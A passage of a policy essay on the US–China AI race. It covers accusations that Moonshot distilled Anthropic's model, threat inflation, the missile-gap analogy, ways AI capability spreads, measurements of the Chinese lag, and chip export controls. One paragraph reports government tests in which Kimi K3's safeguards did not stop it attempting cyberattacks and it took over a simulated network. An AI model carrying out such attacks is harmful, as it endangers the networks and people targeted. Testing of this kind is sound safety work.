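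Within a week, the administration had settled on theft as its explanation. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions against foreign models built on stolen American work. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through large-scale, covert distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. He also said that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with advanced Nvidia chips, "likely to train its AI models" (The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). A Chinese spokesman told Americans to "respect the facts" and stop smearing his country's AI industry. Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

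Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reported that the Commerce Department had opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to American chips, though talk of putting Moonshot on the Entity List was still preliminary. Some people in Silicon Valley discussed banning Chinese open-weight models. A ban would have been awkward for the many companies that, according to CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026), preferred cheaper Chinese models to more powerful American ones. The administration defended open-weight models in general but objected to how Moonshot had built its model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that by late November the administration had imposed further chip restrictions and was cracking down on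 distillation.

The K3 episode comes closer than R1 to the loop that the self-defeat argument describes. A Chinese advance alarmed Washington, which tightened its policy within about four months. K3 may not have been the only cause, though. In February a senior official had already said that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, possibly in breach of export rules, so some tightening might have come anyway.

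The response also differed somewhat from the sprint that the argument predicts. In the earlier model of a leader and a follower, most of these measures aim to reduce *k*, the share of the gap that the follower closes by copying, rather than to raise the leader's speed. They follow from the accusation of theft. If Kratsios was right, part of K3's ability came from Fable, so K3 is weaker evidence of what China can do alone. American progress would also have directly helped to narrow the American lead, whether or not China felt threatened.

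### Who promotes the idea of a race

Political scientists call deliberate or careless exaggeration of a foreign danger "threat inflation", even when the danger is real. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, thinks this has happened with Chinese AI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

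An article in Transformer, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors and based on their joint research, traces the story to 2017. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Military contractors made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar building programme to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres.

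A warning can be true even when the person giving it has a financial interest in it. Transformer accepts that some of the people giving these warnings believe them, and *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) finds that the early writings of Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei show a deep conviction that whoever gets to advanced AI first will win everything. Companies with opposite interests also use the race to justify their preferred policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China cannot catch up, while Nvidia opposes them and says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The companies' interests help explain which policies they recommend, but are little evidence of how dangerous China is.

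Werner worries mainly that American talk of an AI race could push Beijing to join one, or to stop American AI by force, perhaps by moving against Taiwan and its chip factories. In 2024, though, Chinese leaders showed little sign of believing that the loser of such a race would be permanently subjugated.

China has given Americans many reasons to worry, which counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. Its best models are close behind American ones, and K3's success with paying customers is hard to dismiss as something Washington made up. According to Kot, China's 2017 plan called for "leapfrog developments" in military capability. The Chinese armed forces have since asked companies to help choose targets and find American submarines. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China says it will explore paths to general AI.

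Most of this is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim. A country can build excellent models and arm itself with them without putting all its resources into superintelligence. Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led rush to AGI would require. That is reasonable evidence about the government, but weaker evidence about the more ambitious Chinese companies. American officials have good grounds for saying that China is catching up and wants military AI, but much weaker grounds for saying that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence and rule the world with it.

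### The race as an argument against regulation

The race with China has been especially useful to companies that want fewer rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has found companies using it as an argument against regulation since the mid-2010s. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind China. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on the 2025 Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, according to the publication Transformer, and cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data.

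The argument that state AI laws would hold the US back against China has had mixed success. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of the risks of how people used them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which its supporters defended as necessary to beat China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

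In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls trading safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if the lead gained from deregulation lasts, regulation slows companies substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer than the rules would have. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false, and points out that AI spreads so quickly that a country may permanently give up its safeguards for an advantage that disappears in months. The argument that rules need not slow innovation is less convincing, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental standards, such as those for the car industry.

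In the earlier model, the leader gained 1.25 points a month, the follower gained 0.5 on its own, and the lead was six months. Rules that slowed the leader by a tenth would cut that lead by about two weeks. But if the follower's own speed were nine tenths of the leader's, the lead would be one month, and the same rules would erase it. The argument against regulation therefore gets stronger as China gets closer, which may be why Sacks made it the day after K3 appeared. It also depends on the follower being free of such rules, but China regulates its AI companies too.

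American talk of a race can make regulation harder in China as well. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. One Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### The missile gap

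The United States has misjudged a rival's technology before and built up its own weapons as a result. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik on a rocket of the same type. American intelligence officers had little other evidence. Their U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and Khrushchev was boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" that would leave their country open to a surprise attack.

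| | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| American forecast, August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| American estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later count for 1961 | 4 |

The United States had several dozen such missiles by the autumn of 1961, so the gap was in America's favour. The armed services' interests had affected their estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. John Kennedy used the supposed Soviet lead against the Republicans in the 1960 election.

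The United States kept expanding its missile force after the mistake was corrected. Satellites began to return photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters privately that there was no missile gap. The next month Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. McNamara said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

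By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 of these missiles. The Soviet numerical lead that Americans had feared in 1958 had become real about a decade late, and the American build-up may have helped to create it. How much it helped is uncertain, because the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis also spurred Soviet leaders, and Harold Brown's remark that the Soviets kept building regardless of what the Americans did may apply here.

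Unlike missiles, open-weight Chinese models are available for anyone with enough computing power to download and test, so Americans did not have to guess whether K3 worked. They still have to guess how many advanced chips Chinese companies have obtained, what the Chinese military has built in secret and what Chinese leaders intend. The claim that Beijing is racing to superintelligence is more like the 1958 forecast than a test of K3, because it rests on what China might do, and some of the people making it stand to gain contracts or lighter regulation if Washington believes them.

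## How an AI lead spreads to rivals, and how large it is now

Several organisations test Chinese AI models soon after release and track how far the best ones trail American models. Most of their estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months.

Anyone who argues that the US pursuit of an AI lead defeats itself has to explain why the lag is so short. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to learn from American companies and copy them. If that alone keeps them close behind, alarm in Beijing may have had little to do with the short lag.

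### How the technology travels

Rivals can learn a method from a published paper the day it appears, but turning it into a working model still takes months, skilled staff and a great many chips. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, expected open publication to speed the spread of AI and gave the example of TensorFlow, the AI software that Google released to the public in 2015.

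Research now flows in both directions between the United States and China. China produced 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarizes Stanford University's yearly AI Index. The developers of the most capable models now often withhold their training code, data and even model size.

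Releasing a model can show rivals that a method works, even if the method stays secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models to reason through a problem at length before answering. It did not publish the method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way and scored higher than both on an index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best models had been gaining about 6 points a year on that index, and they have gained about 14 a year since reasoning models arrived. So China took four months to pick up one of the most important advances of recent years, and knowing that it was possible saved Chinese researchers from spending money on ideas that would have failed. But DeepSeek also had a strong model without reasoning to build on, released in December 2024, and a country without such a model could have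 done little with the knowledge that reasoning worked.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it the same day without knowing how it was trained. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, which any Chinese company could download. Its largest version scored about the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's best model of two months earlier. American companies now give away much less. Meta's newer Muse Spark is available only as a service, and Google's small open-weight model of April 2026, Gemma 4, scored 142 when Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151, so American open-weight models can explain little of the recent progress of China's best models. Chinese open-weight models may explain more, because Chinese companies can build on one another's work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier Kimi model in November 2025 and noted that a growing number of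 Chinese companies had models among the country's best.

Distillation lets a company copy part of a stronger model's skill without having its weights. The company can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, and it can also have the stronger model grade its own model's work. It can start once the developer starts selling access to the stronger model.

Moonshot has been accused of copying Anthropic's Fable, but it announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Training a model of K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, normally takes longer, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stage of training. Older Claude models may have contributed more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts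 to Chinese labs, but that outsiders don't know how much those labs gained.

scaling01 tried to estimate when large-scale distillation began by looking for an unnatural acceleration. On one popular index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation would explain that, but so would training aimed at the tests on the index, or the fact that scaling01 had picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese labs. scaling01 did not think much of the estimate either.

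K3's cyber skills offer another clue. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing institutes gave it 41 software flaws to exploit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats this as support for the accusation. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping hackers, so anyone copying their answers would collect few useful ones about hacking. But a company that had never tried to teach its model hacking would get the same result.

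Washington has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation" (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026) and was cracking down on it by November. AI companies can also close suspicious accounts or hide their models' reasoning. But they have to show customers the final answers, because that is what they sell, so they can protect a model completely only by keeping it off the market. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, but the company did not put a comparable model on general sale until it released Fable 5 in June.

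Researchers carry know-how that nobody writes down, such as which training runs failed and why. A rival gains it within months of hiring someone, although one person knows only part of how a lab builds a model. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global. Many people who would once have joined American labs now work elsewhere, though the figures don't show that American know-how is leaving for China. China seems able to form strong teams at home. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund and that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

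Theft could transfer the most, because a spy who copied the weights of a frontier model would immediately have the whole model, even if its developer had never released it. Horowitz named hacking as one of the few ways AI could spread if training became too expensive for most countries. Bajraktari, who helped to run the Third Offset, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that China takes a technology, "whether they steal it, distill it, or take the IP", then builds it at home and sells it cheaply around the world. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) gives 5G, drones and solar panels as examples. The five-month lag is some evidence that Chinese companies have not been relying on stolen weights, because a company with a copy of the best American model would have no reason to sell a weaker one. A government could still be using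 stolen weights in secret.

| Channel | What a rival gets | How soon | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published research** | Methods | At once, plus months of work | Chips, data and unwritten know-how |
| **Knowledge that something works** | A direction to try | At once, plus months of work | The method |
| **Open-weight models** | A finished model | The same day | The ability to make the next one |
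| **Distillation** | Part of a model's skill | Weeks or months after the model goes on sale | Whatever the stronger model refuses to answer |
| **Movement of researchers** | Unwritten know-how | Months | Chips, and what other staff know |
| **Theft of weights** | The whole model, released or not | The same day | The ability to make the next one |

None of these channels requires a frightened rival, though fear might lead a government to spend more on spies or on bringing researchers home.

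### Is AI easy or hard to copy?

Scholars were arguing about how fast AI would spread before there was a gap worth measuring. Horowitz applied a general theory that military innovations spread quickly if they are cheap and do not force an army to reorganise, and faster still if businesses want the underlying technology. In the nineteenth century merchants needed railways to ship goods, so companies built them all over the world and no army kept an advantage in railways for long. Few countries have managed to copy stealth technology, which is expensive and has no civilian customers.

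Writers usually cite Horowitz for predicting that AI would spread like the railway and leave little reward for being first. But he also wrote that the leaders could keep their advantage for much longer if the most important military uses came out of military laboratories, or if only the richest countries and companies could afford the computing power.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in the journal *International Security* in 2019 that modern weapons have become too complex to copy. Imperial Germany could match a new British battleship in a few years. China has found it far harder to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with the designs and the money to try, because much of what makes such an aircraft work lies in its builders' experience, which stolen blueprints do not include. Elsa Kania, one of the two analysts who said China was using America's own AI plan, thought the two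 countries might instead innovate almost simultaneously, which would leave neither with much of a first-mover advantage.

Each of these views is partly right about AI. Models have spread as fast as railways did, but mainly to China. Horowitz thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or fast followers, but none of those countries has a model near the top of Epoch's list. Mistral, a French company, released a model in April 2026 that scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 had 16 months earlier. The cost of computing has shut out most countries, as in Horowitz's second scenario, while China has had enough chips and engineers to stay close to the United States.

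Advanced chips and the machines that make them are hard for rivals to copy, like the weapons Gilli and Gilli describe. Whole military systems that use AI may also be hard to copy, since an army has to learn to use them.

Kania's forecast has been most accurate for particular products. ByteDance's Seedance is among the most capable video generators, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached first place in a ranking of coding agents in June 2026. The forecast has not come true so far for general ability. Epoch AI found that American developers made every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025, and no Chinese model ranked first in its later data, which run to August 2026.

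### Measuring the gap in months

Epoch's index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so success on a hard benchmark raises a model's score more than success on an easy one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

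Epoch measures the Chinese lag in months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds when the best American model last scored no higher, ignoring differences of less than a point. It then averages the results. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. The shortest lag was four months and the longest was 14, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024.

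Epoch AI made a similar calculation for open-weight models from January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. This is a fair guide to China as well, because nearly all of its leading models were open-weight. But Epoch used a generous test of whether an open-weight model had caught up. It reran its scoring many times on random samples of the test results, and the model only had to come out ahead in 5 percent of the reruns. If the model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

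The scores Epoch AI published in September allow the stricter comparison for individual Chinese models, each the country's best when it was released.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Newest record-setting American model it had matched | Lag | Points behind the best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 months | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 7 months | 4 |
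| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 6 months | 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6 months | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5 months | 5 |

K3's score could be off by two or three points in either direction. That uncertainty alone would put the lag anywhere from about four to eight months, so a change of a month or two from one model to the next deserves little attention.

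Others have reached roughly similar estimates by different methods. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute, which compared models on cyber tasks alone, placed that model and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In September, a Mozilla study estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the same Harvard audience in October that the American lead was about six months.

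Some reports give the American lead as a percentage instead. Stanford put it at 2.7 percent in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily was reporting a record low of around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

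By contrast, in the latest report, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned on November 27 that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. This warning concerns the future, so it does not contradict the measurements from the summer.

| Source | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
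| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 percent |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber only, in Clark | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
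| Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | October 2026 | About 6 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months |

### Why the figures disagree

Stanford's 2.7 percent gap has no real meaning as a percentage, because it comes from a leaderboard whose zero point is arbitrary. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model about 40 fewer. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing anything about the models. Leaderboards of this sort generally work like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, a 40-point lead means that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. R1 had trailed by only 0.4 percent on the same leaderboard in February 2025, so by this measure the American lead had grown over the year, even though people read Stanford's report as news of near-parity.

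CAISI's scores use the same relation between points and odds but measure success on tasks instead of users' preferences. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which means its odds of completing a task were about 14 times better. If the Chinese model had an even chance of completing some task, the American one would complete it about 93 percent of the time. Both comparisons can be accurate, because either model can answer many of the questions people put to a chatbot well, and the difference appears on harder tasks.

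The gap between two models' scores also shrinks when a test becomes too easy for them, because both score near the maximum. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and V4 Pro scored 90 percent. On PortBench, where models rewrite software tools in a different programming language, they scored 78 and 44 percent.

PortBench also differs in that CAISI built it and keeps it private. Developers can train their models for public tests, deliberately or not. V4 Pro looked about two months behind American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. Epoch warns that its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

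CAISI committed itself to its set of tests before seeing the results, which reduces the concern that it might have exaggerated the American lead. That concern arises because CAISI belongs to NIST, the American standards agency, which describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Epoch's scores also support CAISI's conclusion, putting V4 Pro within a point of GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old. The choice of model accounts for much of the difference between CAISI's eight-month estimate and Epoch's lower figures. Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored almost two points higher and was only six months behind.

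The size of the lead also varies by subject. K3 ranked first in web page design, above Fable, and matched Fable at writing code that gets the most out of a chip. In advanced mathematics it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model seven months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

These comparisons all cover only models that outsiders can use, so if American labs hold back their best models for longer than Chinese labs do, the true lag is longer than the measured one. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, about eight and a half months after Anthropic announced the model and nearly ten months after Anthropic's staff first had access to it. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American labs spend perhaps a month longer on safety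 testing.

Epoch estimates how long ago American models were at China's present level, whereas scaling01 estimated how long Chinese models will take to reach the present American level. The two figures match only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose China is 7 points behind. If American models gain 14 points a year, they passed China's present level six months ago. If Chinese models gain 10 points a year, they will need more than eight months to reach the present American level. Reports of a six-month lag and an eight-month lag may therefore describe the same situation.

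China's lag grows by a day every day until a new Chinese model appears, then drops. K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News, although K3 itself had not become worse. Journalists mostly write about the gap just after a Chinese release, when it is narrowest.

### Lost, shared or kept

Since early 2025, Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about four to seven months on Epoch's index, with no clear trend. American developers have kept their lead throughout, but Chinese developers have matched their earlier capabilities roughly half a year later.

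A half-year lead could still be enough for an official who wants to use an ability before anyone else has it. For example, being the only country able to find certain software flaws might be valuable even for six months, because an attacker can use that ability immediately. But the lead gives effectively no advantage in anything that takes years to build or to teach to an army, since China will have an equivalent model before the equipment is ready. The lead is also much smaller than the three years or more that some experts claimed for the United States in October 2022.

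Epoch's figures make the loss look more sudden than it was. The lag reached 14 months in 2024 partly because the best American models had barely improved. Claude 3 Opus, the best model of February 2024, scored less than half a point more than GPT-4 had a year earlier, so a Chinese company that matched GPT-4 had almost matched Claude 3 Opus too. Any Chinese progress in those months would have cut the lag sharply.

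The evidence since then does not fully support either side of the argument about American policy. From R1 to K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year and the best American score by about 13. The American rate was roughly twice what it had been before reasoning models. The United States announced that it wanted unchallenged dominance and invested enormous sums, but its lead neither widened much nor collapsed. In the leader-and-follower model described earlier, the lead in months stays the same when both sides speed up in proportion, which is close to what happened.

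Both sides sped up largely because they adopted the same method of training models to reason, which suggests that the ordinary spread of techniques explains much of the steady lag. Fear could also be a cause. China might have fallen further behind if its leaders had worried less about American AI, or caught up if American companies had spent less. If the lag does widen to nine months this winter, supporters of chip controls and of the crackdown on distillation will have their best evidence yet, though one slow season for Chinese releases would have much the same effect on the lag.

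### Beyond China

Once a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model, every country can use it, so the United States no longer has exclusive access to those abilities. Users outside China have many such models to choose from. Gul reports that within a year of the phone maker Xiaomi releasing its first model, its models accounted for nearly a fifth of all the text processed on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. A model from Meituan, a food-delivery company, reached OpenRouter's top three in its first month. Price is part of the appeal. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53 percent.

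Criminals and small states get the same access as everyone else. When UK AISI and CAISI tested K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one attempt out of ten, it took over an entire simulated network unaided, though the network had weak defences and nobody guarding it. Four American models had already done this, but their developers can watch for misuse and cut off customers, whereas nobody can recall K3's weights once people have downloaded them. UK AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

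An American advance can therefore strengthen states that were never part of the competition. Russia cannot train a model like K3, but with enough chips it could run one. Horowitz expected AI to attract rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, because it could do work their armed forces cannot find recruits for. Such countries can now adapt a Chinese model without asking Washington or Beijing.

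They gain a model, but not the ability to make the next one. How close they stay to the frontier will depend mostly on what Chinese companies choose to share, and those companies may share less in the future. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

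## Whether export controls preserve the lead or speed its loss

A country can protect a technological lead by advancing faster or by slowing its rival. American companies advance by building more data centres and training better models. The US government slows China by restricting sales of the chips and machinery that Chinese companies need, an approach strategists call denial.

Export controls are a harder test of the argument that pursuing a lead is self-defeating, because they both provoke China and slow it down. If the United States only speeds up its own AI development, China can respond with all its resources. Export controls may alarm China more, but they also take away some of its means of responding. They are self-defeating only if the extra effort they provoke advances China more than the controls set it back, so it isn't enough to show that they alarmed China and made it spend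 more on chips.

In the earlier model, the lead started at six months. If controls make Chinese effort 30 percent less productive and China tries no harder, the lead grows to 7.2 months. China would have to raise its effort by 43 percent to bring the lead back to six months, and if it doubled its effort, the lead would fall to 4.4 months. Controls can take effect at once, whereas chip factories take years to build, so a policy that eventually shortened the lead would probably lengthen it first.

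### Four years of controls

The Biden administration's October 2022 export controls covered both advanced chips and the machinery used to make them. Officials gave military reasons, such as China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, denied any wish to stifle China's economy. Many observers didn't believe this. Kot quotes the analyst Gregory Allen, who thought the aim was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI".

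The first rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China a version of its H100 with slower connections, the H800. A year later Washington dropped the connection-speed test, so the rules now covered the H800. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20.

| Date | What the United States did | Effect on Chinese buyers |
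|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the most powerful chips and for advanced chipmaking machinery | Lost the H100 but could buy the H800 |
| October 2023 | Dropped the connection-speed test | Lost the H800 but could buy the H20 |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more machinery | Had less memory for Chinese-designed AI chips |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Lost the H20 until Washington relented in July |
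| December 2025 | Agreed to H200 sales to approved customers | Could buy a far better chip, if Beijing allowed it |
| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | May lose much of their access to rented chips |

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing worldwide in tiers. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

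The decision to sell the H200 was a bigger reversal. It followed a summit between Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang argued that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The US government also earned money from the sales by collecting a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

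The administration also had strategic reasons for loosening the controls. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, it believed that China could have "good enough" computing power without endangering the American edge, and that the sales would help keep American technology the standard. Tom's Hardware reports that officials also feared the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese chipmakers into self-reliance and bringing them close to catching Nvidia.

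Critics replied that chips were scarce. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the H200 uses the same limited manufacturing capacity as newer chips, so each one sold to China leaves American companies with one fewer. On this view, selling the H200 slows AI development in the United States as well as speeding it up in China.

By the summer of 2026, US officials were paying more attention to chips that Chinese companies rented. The controls applied to shipping a chip to China, but not to using one in Malaysia over the internet. In January the House had voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a government review of the practice followed the release of Kimi K3, the model whose developer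 Kratsios had accused of using Nvidia chips in Thailand.

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Chinese companies expected tighter rules and hurried to reserve computing capacity abroad, three unnamed people told Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

The new rule took effect on November 19. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced American chips for any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China more than 12 million units of computing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips it takes to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,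 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's export bureau published the rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The bureau's head had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. American policy seems to have changed direction partly because different officials were in charge, and not only because of anything China did.

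### The case that controls backfire

Critics of the controls make three claims about how China responds, and need a fourth to reach their conclusion.

1. Controls make self-sufficiency urgent, since China can no longer count on American chips.
2. They give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a home market without their strongest competitor.
3. They reward Chinese developers for finding methods that need fewer chips.
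4. These gains are worth more to China than the chips it has lost.

Before the controls, Nvidia had 90 percent of China's AI chip market, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese company that bought from Huawei instead got a weaker chip and less mature software. The controls gave even companies that preferred Nvidia a reason to prepare to lose access to its chips.

State funding grew as well. China's main government-backed chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion, or roughly $47 billion, in 2024. The third round was slightly larger than the first two combined. But the second round was already 47 percent larger than the first, and the same growth again would have produced a third round of about 300 billion yuan. This is a crude projection from two figures, and the fund is only one channel of state support, but it suggests that most of the money would have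 come without the controls.

Self-sufficiency was also official Chinese policy long before 2022. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan released in 2015, set a target of meeting 70 percent of the country's chip needs domestically by 2025, which China missed. American restrictions also predate 2022. In 2018 Washington cut off American parts to the telecommunications company ZTE, which had to halt its main operations, and in 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List. So the controls intensified a policy that China already had and that earlier American restrictions had strengthened.

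The evidence for a protected market is stronger. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*), the share Nvidia once had. Huawei has also brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026), but admits it can't meet demand.

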